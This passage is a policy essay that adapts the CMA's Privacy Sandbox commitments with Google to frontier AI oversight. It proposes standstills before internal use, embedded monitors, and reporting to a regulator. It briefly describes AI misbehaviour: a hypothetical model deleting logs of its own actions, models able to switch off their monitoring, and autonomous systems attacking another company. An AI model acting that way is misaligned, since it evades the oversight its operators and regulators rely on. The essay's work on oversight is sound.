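A frontier AI developer could reasonably have to wait before training a model, before letting its staff use it for their work, or before launching it to outsiders.

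A regulator could change the most at the start of training, when it could ask for different safeguards or extra tests before the company had spent heavily on the model. But no model exists to test at that point, and the developer can only estimate what it will be able to do. The CMA designed its standstill for weighing evidence about finished tools. During a standstill before training, a regulator would have little evidence to weigh, and companies would argue about when training starts, since many models begin as modified versions of earlier ones. It makes more sense to require notice and a testing plan at this point.

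Launch looks like the closest equivalent to removing cookies, because outsiders feel the effects from that day. It is also fairly visible, although what counts as a launch can be unclear. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, for example, went only to selected partners. The bigger problem is that a developer might never launch a model. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general launch of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Google's standstill never started because the company abandoned the risky step of removing cookies. If an AI developer's standstill began only at launch, the developer could take the risky step of using a model to build its successor without triggering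 the standstill.

Internal use is therefore the best trigger for the main standstill, because by then there is a model to test and the company has not yet built its own work around it. But internal use is hard to define. Staff try out unfinished versions throughout training, and a company could describe a lot of ordinary work as testing, just as Chrome could have cleared cookies every 31 days. The definition needs to limit how many people may use the model, and which systems it may access, before the standstill ends. A second, shorter wait should come before launch, because a model that is safe enough for a few hundred trained employees may not be safe for millions of strangers.

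### How long to wait when a new model arrives every fortnight

Google first announced the removal of cookies in January 2020 and was still planning it four years later, so a pause of 60 or even 120 days was comparatively short. AI developers work much faster. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, launched on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth in seven weeks. At that pace of roughly one model every two weeks, Google DeepMind would release about four more during a 60-day standstill on one model, and about eight during a 120-day standstill.

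The waits could overlap, so each model would come out two months later, but the developer would not have to launch fewer models. The regulator, however, would have about four assessments of this one developer's models open at any time, or eight if it always used the full 120 days. It could hardly give each the attention that the CMA meant to give to cookies. Some of the models may be variants of one another, in which case one full assessment could address many of the same issues for all the variants.

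AI developers already face waits, but these are shorter than the CMA's 60-day minimum. The American government's voluntary scheme provides for access up to 30 days before launch. Anthropic's wait is 14 days and delays only one kind of internal use.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Much of the difference is presumably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and competitors need not wait.

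The estimate is evidence against using waiting periods to slow AI down, but it is much less relevant to a standstill used for inspection. If outsiders discover during a thirty-day standstill that a model can switch off its own monitoring, the standstill is worthwhile even if it delays the field by only a few hours. But if nobody has the access or staff to inspect the model, the company loses a month for no benefit.

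A standstill of 30 days, with one possible extension to 60, seems reasonable for a new model, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. American developers already have to allow for a period of up to 30 days, and at Google DeepMind's recent pace the regulator would have about two assessments open at a time. The CMA resisted a longer standstill because it expected to know the tools well beforehand. An AI regulator would also need to know the model well beforehand, because 30 days would be too short if it were seeing the model for the first time.

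### Draft clauses for a frontier AI developer

The following draft adapts the Google text to an AI developer and is meant to close the gaps described above. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. *Purpose.* These commitments address the regulator's concerns, set out in an annex, that without outside scrutiny a model could give substantial help to an attacker, or could act against its operators' instructions without their noticing or being able to stop it.
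2. *Criteria.* The developer will take into account (a) the help a model could give to attackers, (b) its staff's ability to detect and stop unintended actions, (c) the security of the model against theft, (d) the benefits to users and the cost to them of delay, and (e) technical feasibility and cost. Before training ends, the developer and the regulator will agree minimum results for (a) to (c). Factors (d) and (e) cannot excuse a failure to reach them.
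3. *Scope.* The commitments cover every model that any company in the group trains with more than an agreed amount of computing, under any name and in any product, and every modified version of such a model.
4. *Training.* The developer will notify the regulator before it starts to train a covered model, and will provide a testing plan. It need not wait for a reply.
5. *Concerns.* If the regulator raises a concern in writing, the two sides have five working days to resolve it. The developer will not take the disputed step during that time.
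6. *Standstill before internal use.* The developer will wait 30 days before its staff use a new model for anything except testing and safety research. The regulator may extend this once, to 60 days. The period starts when the regulator has access to the model and the agreed test results. Until it ends, no more than 100 named people may use the model, and the model may not act on the systems that run the company. If a model does not exceed an already assessed one on the agreed tests, the wait is seven days.
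7. *Launch.* The developer will give 14 days' notice before anyone outside the company, including a selected partner, can use the model. The regulator may extend this to 30 days if the model, its safeguards or its intended users have changed since the standstill.
8. *Equal treatment.* Safeguards that apply to customers also apply to the developer's own staff, unless the regulator agrees to an exception.
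9. *Objections.* The developer will not proceed while a written objection from the regulator stands. An objection lapses after 30 days unless the regulator has begun formal proceedings.
10. *Evasion.* The developer will not circumvent these commitments by action or omission, for instance by splitting up a training run or moving it to a partner. It may make urgent safety fixes at once if it tells the regulator the same day.

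The minimum results in clause 2 differ most from the Google text. The CMA could leave its criteria unweighted because a bad trade-off would have cost publishers money, and it could have pressed Google to adjust the tools afterwards. However, a developer cannot take back help that its model has already given to an attacker. The drawback is that the two sides must agree on a fixed threshold before they know what the model will be like, and they may choose a poor one.

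Clause 9 gives the regulator a power to block, which the CMA lacked, but only for a month. After that, the regulator must rely on whatever legal powers it has. As of December 2026, the European Commission's powers come closest to what a regulator would need.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in late March 2027 and gives the regulator access and test results on 6 April. Its staff could start using the model on 6 May. On 20 April the regulator's testers report that the model, when doing programming work, sometimes deletes the logs of its actions. The developer misses the 27 April deadline to fix this, so the regulator extends the standstill to 5 June. By late May the developer has moved the logs to a system the model cannot reach, and the testers confirm that the fix works. Staff start using the model on 5 June. To launch on 1 July, the developer must give notice by 17 June.

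Without the commitments, the programmers could have had the model in early April, but it would have tended to delete logs. The commitments mean the company loses 60 days of internal use, and in that time a competitor working at Google DeepMind's autumn pace would launch about four models. Few developers would accept that delay if their competitors didn't have to, so a regulator would do better to negotiate one text with all the leading developers than to start with a single company.

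## Putting monitors inside the company

Under the draft clauses for an AI developer, no more than 100 named people may use a new model during the standstill. A regulator that meets the developer once a month cannot tell whether the number is 100 or 1,000. Somebody has to read the access logs and know the company's systems well enough to notice when a log is missing. In the Privacy Sandbox case, a bank hired by Google and a consultancy brought in by the bank did this job, rather than the CMA's own staff.

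### ING Bank and S-RM at Google

Paragraph 32 of the commitments required Google to appoint a monitoring trustee at its own expense, subject to the CMA's continuing approval. On 23 March 2022, nearly six weeks after the commitments took effect, the CMA (2022) approved ING Bank, a Dutch bank with a department for trustee work. Choosing a bank makes some sense because competition authorities often use trustees after mergers to check that a company sells the businesses it promised to sell, and much of that work consists of reading records and reporting on them.

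ING's remit covered the limits on data, the rules against self-preferencing, and attempts to evade either. The CMA itself handled larger questions, such as whether the new tools worked well enough. Besides sending quarterly reports, ING had to tell the CMA promptly in writing if it reasonably suspected a breach, even an accidental one. It could propose corrective measures to Google, and advertising firms could contact it with questions about its part of the commitments.

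The CMA had expected from the start that the trustee would need technical help. ING drew up a shortlist, then interviewed several firms with the CMA and checked them for conflicts of interest. On 26 September 2022, seven and a half months after the commitments began, the CMA approved S-RM, a UK-based consultancy whose team included data scientists and people who had worked in online advertising. According to the CMA's second update report (2022), S-RM's main task was to analyse how data moved inside Google's systems and who could access it. ING remained responsible for advising the CMA.

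An annex to the commitments listed what the trustee had to examine. The most concrete item was the access logs for data that Google's advertising systems were not supposed to use. ING had to list every time those systems, or people connected with them, accessed the data, and give the justification for each. Fighting fraud was a permitted reason. If an advertising engineer had opened a set of Chrome browsing histories, the entry would have had to show that the purpose was fraud prevention and that the access went no further.

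ING also read Google's records of how it had applied the design criteria in important decisions, and checked how Google's guidelines on contact between the Chrome and advertising teams worked in practice. A related safeguard was a secure store for documents that outside companies had marked as confidential. To get a problem fixed, an advertising firm might need to show Chrome's engineers how its product worked, but it would not want Google's competing product team to read that file.

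Finally, ING checked staff training and the channel employees could use to report violations. By the end of September 2022, more than 90% of staff in the relevant working groups had completed the training, as had everyone who represented Google at the World Wide Web Consortium. Completion rates are easy to collect, but they are only evidence that staff were told the rules.

### What a clean report can show

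In its report for July to September 2022, the CMA said that ING had not told it of any breach and concluded that Google had complied with every part of the commitments.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The data limits were not yet in force, as the CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023) confirmed, so Google could not have broken them. ING could only check whether Google was preparing to comply. S-RM joined four days before the quarter ended. During the same quarter, ING had Google add detail to its logs and decision records so that reviewers could properly challenge particular design choices. The earlier records were presumably not detailed enough for that.

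The rules against self-preferencing already applied. A clean report on compliance with them means that ING found nothing wrong in the records Google kept and the procedures Google showed it. It cannot rule out a favour that two colleagues arranged in an unrecorded conversation. Chrome's engineers could also have favoured Google's advertising systems unintentionally, by designing a tool around the systems they knew best, and their notes would have shown no sign of wrongdoing.

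The monitoring may still have prevented some breaches. Employees have a reason not to open a file if they know an outsider will ask why they did. Nobody can measure this effect, because the logs don't show breaches that were prevented. The better records are a more certain benefit, because the CMA could use them whether or not ING found a violation.

### Monitors at Microsoft and in the Google search case

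American courts had tried something similar two decades earlier. In November 2002 a federal court approved a settlement over Microsoft's illegal protection of its Windows monopoly. It created a Technical Committee of three experts. The government and Microsoft each chose one member, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and the engineers it hired. The committee and its staff could read source code, interview employees and work from an office at the company. In return, the settlement barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court. That probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but the government would have had to build any case from other evidence.

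The committee did its most useful work on documentation. Microsoft had to license the protocols that Windows computers used to exchange data with its servers, so that rivals could build compatible products. The committee's engineers tested the documents and kept finding errors. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the material, and the court's supervision, originally due to end in 2007, continued until May 2011. The work was slow, but the committee had a great advantage over ING because a programmer can follow a protocol document and see whether the resulting software works. ING had no such test for whether a team weighed its rivals' interests fairly.

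The European Commission went further in 2004, when it found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, partly by withholding the same kind of information, and ordered the company to accept and pay for a monitoring trustee. In 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from candidates Microsoft had proposed. His assessments of Microsoft's documentation helped the Commission justify a fine of €280.5 million in July 2006. But in September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance struck down the trustee's mandate, though it upheld most of the original decision. The court accepted that the Commission could hire experts to advise it, but ruled that it could not force a company to open its offices, staff and source code to an outsider who acted independently of the Commission, with no time limit, and make the company pay for him. In 2009 the Commission replaced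 the trustee with technical consultants it called on when needed.

This problem did not arise with Google's trustee because Google had agreed to the appointment. An AI developer that offers commitments could also agree to a monitor. Without the developer's consent, a regulator needs a law that provides for one. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but that probably does not extend to a team working inside the company for several years.

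The newest such committee also concerns Google, in the case over its illegal search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that a Technical Committee would assist the government plaintiffs, who would keep the power to enforce the judgment. The committee's work includes helping to set up a yearly check on whether rivals still qualify to receive Google's data. The plaintiffs had wanted to audit rivals only when they became suspicious, but Mehta objected that the damage would probably have happened by then. Both sides appealed early in 2026, and one year after the judgment it is too soon to compare the committee's results with those at Microsoft.

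### METR's pilot at four companies

AI companies have let outsiders in without any court order. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues against relying on pre-launch testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

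METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried a broader approach in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR private information about how the company used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

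METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

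If the monitoring of Google could have ended without a public explanation, the CMA would have received reports only while they were favourable, and the arrangement would have been nearly worthless.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Its stated aim, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions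 with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Three weeks later, METR published its first results under the new terms, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company that uses AI to build better AI might advance faster than anyone can check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

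Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version, which contained details an outsider could not have found. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

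As far as METR's figures show, nothing Anthropic published was false, since 1.97 is less than two. But the wording reassured readers more than the private analysis justified. In the Privacy Sandbox case, too, the CMA needed to know more than whether Google's public statements were literally true.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI as well. The programme that followed is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own subject and terms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

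Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve each person on the team. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is not employee-like access.

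Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because embedded access is meant to address a danger that begins before launch. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

Apollo has more time. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, subject to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI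 declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over coffee that her team turned off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down training. If Apollo has no access to that monitor's records, it can't publish the story unless OpenAI confirms it, and otherwise can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong and gossip is poor evidence. But it lets the company control whether Apollo can publish what it learns from informal conversations, which are one of the main things embedding adds to ordinary testing.

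Assessors inside a company might not be able to talk freely with its engineers. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

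METR's assignment at OpenAI looks stronger in one respect, because METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It is investigating the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, which seems fair. The work may well improve safety, but it is not much of a check on OpenAI.

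### What each monitor can see and tell

| Monitor | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | Who can redact | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING Bank and S-RM at Google, from 2022 | Google chose ING and ING chose S-RM, both with the CMA's approval | Google | Access logs, design records, contact rules, training | The commitments gave Google no right to redact reports to the CMA | CMA |
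| Technical Committee at Microsoft, 2002 to 2011 | Microsoft and the government chose one member each; those two chose the third | Microsoft | Source code, staff, documents | Findings confidential and barred from use in court | Government plaintiffs |
| EU trustee at Microsoft, from 2005 | European Commission, from Microsoft's candidates | Microsoft, until the 2007 ruling | Source code, staff, documents | The Commission decided what to publish | European Commission |
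| METR's pilot at four companies, early 2026 | Companies volunteered and could leave silently | METR's donors | Internal models, chains of thought, private information on AI use | Each company, for its own information | Each company privately, then the public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Nearly what Anthropic's risk team sees | Anthropic | The public |
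| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing and equipment | Selected models, tests and transcripts | OpenAI | OpenAI's board committee in full; the public in part |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI | Not disclosed in the published terms | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | The public |

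The AI evaluators can see things ING had no reason to look at, and they can publish, which ING did not do. But none of them reports to a public authority.

AI evaluators also lack a clear rule to check against, whereas ING could compare an access log with a written ban. Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator therefore gives an expert opinion, which can be very valuable, but the company can always answer with its own.

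Commitments can narrow the problem by covering facts that an outsider can check, such as whether more than 100 people used a model, whether staff worked under the same safeguards as customers, and whether the developer ran every test in its plan. A monitor should report on compliance with these commitments separately from its opinion about the model's dangers, so that a dispute over the opinion does not delay the response to a clear breach.

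### Whether monitors become captured

A monitor is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the company it is supposed to watch. This rarely requires a bribe, because people who share an office start to see problems the same way, and a monitor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR was too small for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

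METR's account of its own pilot supports part of this. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected both the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its conclusions.

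Money does not explain this behaviour, because METR had its own funding, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it could not get access elsewhere. Paying evaluators from an independent fund, a common suggestion, would therefore remove only one source of pressure.

There is also evidence against capture. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A wholly captured evaluator would probably not have published that, or the point about the factor of two. But neither finding prevented an Anthropic launch, and the harder test will come when an evaluator wants to report one that would.

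When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but that precedent also shows that monitors can be captured. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks. Those examiners were public employees with legal powers, so having an official appoint the monitor does not by itself prevent capture.

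Rotation is the usual remedy when monitors grow too close to the company they oversee. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, which is far too slow for an industry where a developer may launch several models in two months. Rotating whole organisations would be difficult because so few exist; METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rotating individuals would be easier. With a team of six, replacing two people every six months would limit each person to 18 months while always leaving four who know the company's systems. Newcomers would make the team less efficient, but they would also raise concerns that the others had stopped worrying about.

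Regulator approval also makes it harder for the company to get rid of a monitor it dislikes. Google could not have replaced ING with a friendlier firm unless the CMA agreed. OpenAI, by contrast, approves the individual Transluce staff who assess it. Developers need some say over who sees their most valuable secrets, because a careless or dishonest evaluator could do real damage. A fair compromise would let the developer object to a named person on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and have the regulator decide. The same rule should apply to removing someone.

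The direct reporting line seems the most valuable of the three protections. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because publication could help other developers. That is a reasonable ground for keeping something out of a public report, but a weak one for keeping it out of a confidential report to a regulator. Under Google's commitments, the CMA also received whatever information Google gave ING for its monitoring reports. The CMA could therefore examine the material and disagree with its own trustee, so a monitor that had grown too friendly with Google would have risked embarrassment.

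An AI developer's monitor should therefore send its unredacted report to the regulator and the company at the same time, so that nobody can negotiate the wording first. A public version could follow, with redactions marked. If the monitor leaves early or loses access, the regulator should learn of it within a day and the public soon afterwards. In December 2026, the European Commission's AI Office would be the most natural recipient, since it can already demand information from developers and act on what it learns. It would need secure systems to hold the evidence and enough specialists to question the monitor's interpretation of it.

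## Running the reports and the consultation

Much of ING's work was confidential, and so were the monthly meetings between Google and the CMA. Outsiders followed the case mainly through reports that Google and the CMA published every three months. Advertising firms learned from these reports what worried the CMA while there was still time to argue with it.

### The quarterly cycle

After each calendar quarter, Google sent the CMA a progress report on its tools, its timetable and its responses to comments from the CMA and other companies. It also sent a signed statement that it had complied with the commitments. ING sent a separate monitoring statement. Google then published its progress report, and the CMA published its own report alongside it.

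In the first of these, in July 2022, the CMA (2022) said it planned to continue at least until the standstill. It asked the industry where it should focus and whether Google had mischaracterised any part of the plan. It left out details that could identify companies that had raised problems.

The early 2024 cycle began in January, when the CMA published its views on the last quarter of 2023 and asked for comments by 27 February. It heard from 25 companies and other interested parties, put their points to Google, and published the results in April. A small advertising firm that objected in February therefore had a fair chance of reading Google's answer two months later.

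Each CMA report opened with a six-row dashboard covering consultation with the industry, the CMA's own involvement, the standstill, Google's use of data, self-preferencing, and reporting. Every row gave a compliance rating and the CMA's level of focus on that area. By 2024, tables of concerns about each tool made up most of the report. The April tables showed the CMA's January view beside its updated one.

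The January report listed about 70 concerns and the April report listed 111. The April total included 27 privacy concerns based on the ICO's assessment. The CMA had left these out in January because the ICO was still working on the assessment. Most of the other additions were new complaints from the industry.

Both totals include settled points, which the CMA kept in the same tables as open disputes. It had already accepted Google's position on four of January's ten concerns about Topics. It agreed, for instance, that sites shouldn't choose their own topics, since they would have a reason to game the system. In November 2024 the CMA (2024) moved the resolved issues into an appendix.

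### One concern about Topics

Topics matched the names of the sites a person visited to a list of 469 subjects, such as "Arts & Entertainment". Each week Chrome worked out the person's top five subjects, and an advertising firm could receive up to three subjects from the last three weeks. Google controlled the list, and the concern was that it might change the list to help itself.

If Google merged cycling, running and football into a single topic called sport, a bicycle shop that advertised through one of Google's rivals would find it harder to reach cyclists. Google could still identify cyclists from their searches and sell the shop adverts on its own sites.

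In January 2024, Google told the CMA that it was developing "robust governance arrangements" and was interested in giving industry bodies a more active role. The CMA thought handing the list to an outside, industry-run group could resolve the concern, and asked Google for a plan with a timeline.

By April, Google had no near-term plans to hand over the list and had said only that it did not rule out involving outside bodies in the long term. The ICO had meanwhile raised a different concern, that Google would add topics for commercial reasons without adding privacy protections to match. More detailed topics make it easier to identify a person, but Google believed they might also earn more money for the firms using the tool.

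The CMA's preferred solution, an industry-run group, might stop Google from rigging the list, but the group's members would also profit from more detailed topics. The CMA (2024) said that any change meant to make the list more useful would need compensating privacy controls. It still did not know who would make such decisions or when Google would settle the matter, and it again asked for a plan with a timeline.

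By November Google had proposed to consult the industry, probably for three weeks, before any significant change to the list, and to publish a record of its decision. The CMA thought this could resolve the privacy concern if the process worked, although Google would still have made the decision. The CMA took ten months to get from a general assurance to a draft procedure, and by then Google had dropped its plan to remove cookies. The tables included no deadline for Google's answers, so a concern could stay at "we await further details" from one report to the next.

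### Why Google was rated compliant

Google received a "compliant" rating in all six rows in both January and April 2024. The CMA explained that the rating meant Google had followed the required process and was working with the two regulators on their remaining concerns. It did not mean the tools were good enough.

The difference mattered most for Protected Audience, the tool that ran advertising auctions on the user's own device. Several sellers could each hold a first round, and one company would run the final round. Google Ad Manager, Google's selling tool for publishers, would take part only if it also ran the final round, so a publisher that wanted bids from Google's exchange would have had to let Google run that round. The CMA feared that this could extend Google's market power and called the issue a high priority. In the same report, it rated Google compliant with the rules against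 self-preferencing.

This is defensible because the tools were unfinished and the commitments gave Google time to fix them. If the CMA had treated every bad draft as a breach, Google would have had good reason to stop showing it drafts.

But readers learn little from a rating that never changes. In July 2022 the CMA even rated Google compliant with the standstill, a duty that had not yet begun, and entered "None" under both actions taken and next steps. The column on the CMA's level of focus was more informative. Between July 2022 and January 2024, the CMA raised both the standstill and Google's use of data from lower to medium focus.

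Several companies accused Google of breaking the commitments. In January some complained that it had launched a measure against hidden tracking without consulting enough, and the CMA replied that Google had given sufficient notice. In April others alleged that Google was favouring its own advertising products. The CMA found no breach but raised the underlying issues with Google as design concerns. This was probably more useful to the complainants than a flat rejection, but it meant that serious complaints did not appear on the dashboard.

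An AI regulator could avoid the confusion by separately rating whether the developer followed the procedure and whether the regulator would object if the model launched that day. In April 2024, Google would have passed the first test and failed the second.

### What the CMA learned from Google's rivals

Advertising firms receive more invitations to bid than their computers can handle, so they filter out the less promising ones. Protected Audience made this filtering harder. Google suggested two workarounds, one of which was for sellers to store and reuse earlier responses. In January the CMA asked the industry whether the workarounds were adequate. Firms replied that reusing responses was complicated, made buyers depend on sellers, and hid the true pattern of demand. In April the CMA said that the design could favour Google's own buying tools, which had the capacity to answer far more invitations.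 A regulator's staff could have spotted the general risk, but they would have struggled to judge the workaround without running a bidding system themselves.

Outside complaints had also helped change a design early on. Google's First Party Sets proposal would have let sites with a common owner keep sharing data about their visitors after cookies were removed. Other companies objected that this would favour large platforms, and the CMA doubted that users would know which sites belonged together. By July 2022 Google had revised the proposal to focus on specific uses, which the CMA considered an improvement.

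Google's rivals were good informants because they stood to lose money and employed engineers who worked with the tools. They also had reasons to exaggerate, and the CMA turned down many of their requests. For example, some companies wanted automatic data sharing among more than five associated sites, but the CMA accepted Google's limit.

Their larger weakness was that they mostly reported harm to themselves. Few advertising firms will complain that a tool reveals too much about the people they want to reach. The ICO had to make that case, which it did by checking the tools against its published expectations for online advertising. It joined the CMA's discussions with Google and held separate meetings, which the CMA attended.

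One of the ICO's concerns was the tool that reported whether adverts had led to purchases. Chrome added random noise to the results to protect individuals, and a number called epsilon set how much. A lower epsilon means more noise and more privacy. One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, that factor is about 2.7. Google was provisionally allowing values up to 64, where the factor has 28 digits and the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. The ICO wanted Google to justify this limit or test for a better one. It also doubted that Google would get useful feedback from the firms using the tool, because they had an interest in keeping the data as detailed as possible.

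The ICO's assessment of Protected Audience raised a similar problem. Most of the significant changes to that tool had made it more useful to advertisers, and one had removed a safeguard against targeting groups as small as a single person. Google said firms would not adopt a tool that wasn't useful enough. A consultation answered mainly by those firms could only add to the pressure to make it more useful. The ICO's detailed objections countered that pressure, but the CMA didn't publish them until more than two years after it accepted the commitments.

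### The browser screen that Microsoft forgot

A European case shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own reports. In December 2009 Microsoft settled a competition case by promising the European Commission that it would show Windows users in Europe a screen for choosing a web browser. The promise was binding for five years. A court had struck down the mandate of the Commission's trustee at Microsoft two years earlier, and this time the Commission left Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

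From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft failed to show the screen to about 15 million people in the EU who used one version of Windows 7. In December 2011, Microsoft filed a compliance report believing that the screen was reaching every computer it should. It later blamed a technical error. The Commission learned of the problem from outside Microsoft, reportedly from the company's competitors, and fined it €561 million in March 2013. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, acknowledged that the Commission had been naive to let Microsoft police itself.

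Microsoft probably wasn't lying, which makes the case more worrying. Signing a compliance statement gives a company a reason to be honest, but it doesn't help if the company hasn't checked whether the statement is true. The breach lasted 14 months, even though anybody could have noticed the missing screen by buying a new computer and switching it on. Outsiders can't see how an AI developer uses an unreleased model, so a similar mistake there could last much longer.

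### Who would raise the alarm about AI

Competing developers could take the role that Google's rivals played, and they would be most useful for catching unequal treatment, such as a company skipping a standstill that the others observed. They have the skills, and they can test each other's launched models within hours. But a competitor's unsafe model doesn't usually cost them money, and if they demand stricter treatment of it, they may soon face the same treatment themselves.

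Large customers have more to lose. A bank that uses a model to write software will notice if the model starts to ignore instructions, and its engineers can document the fault. But it will notice only after launch, and only in the kind of work it uses the model for.

Insurers also have money at stake, and they can demand information before covering a company. In 2025, however, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. An insurer that has excluded a risk has little reason to investigate it. Even an insurer that covers AI will limit what it pays, so the worst disaster would cost it no more than a moderately bad one.

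Academics are more likely to care about harm to the public, and some contributed to the Google case. A company pointed the CMA to a 2023 paper by Senol and Acar, which had found that Google made the overwhelming majority of requests for certain identifying details about people's browsers. The researchers could measure this because websites' requests are visible from outside. Academics would have nothing to measure if only a developer's staff could use its model.

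That leaves employees, who know the most but also take the greatest risk by speaking. California's frontier AI law protects staff from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a monitor has been off for a week may not qualify. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

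The best substitutes for Google's rivals are an AI developer's employees before a model launches and its customers afterwards. A regulator should give the developer's staff in every job a confidential way to contact it directly. It should also pay some outside specialists to argue against the developer's claims, since nobody in AI has a strong commercial reason to do that on the public's behalf.

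### What AI developers report now

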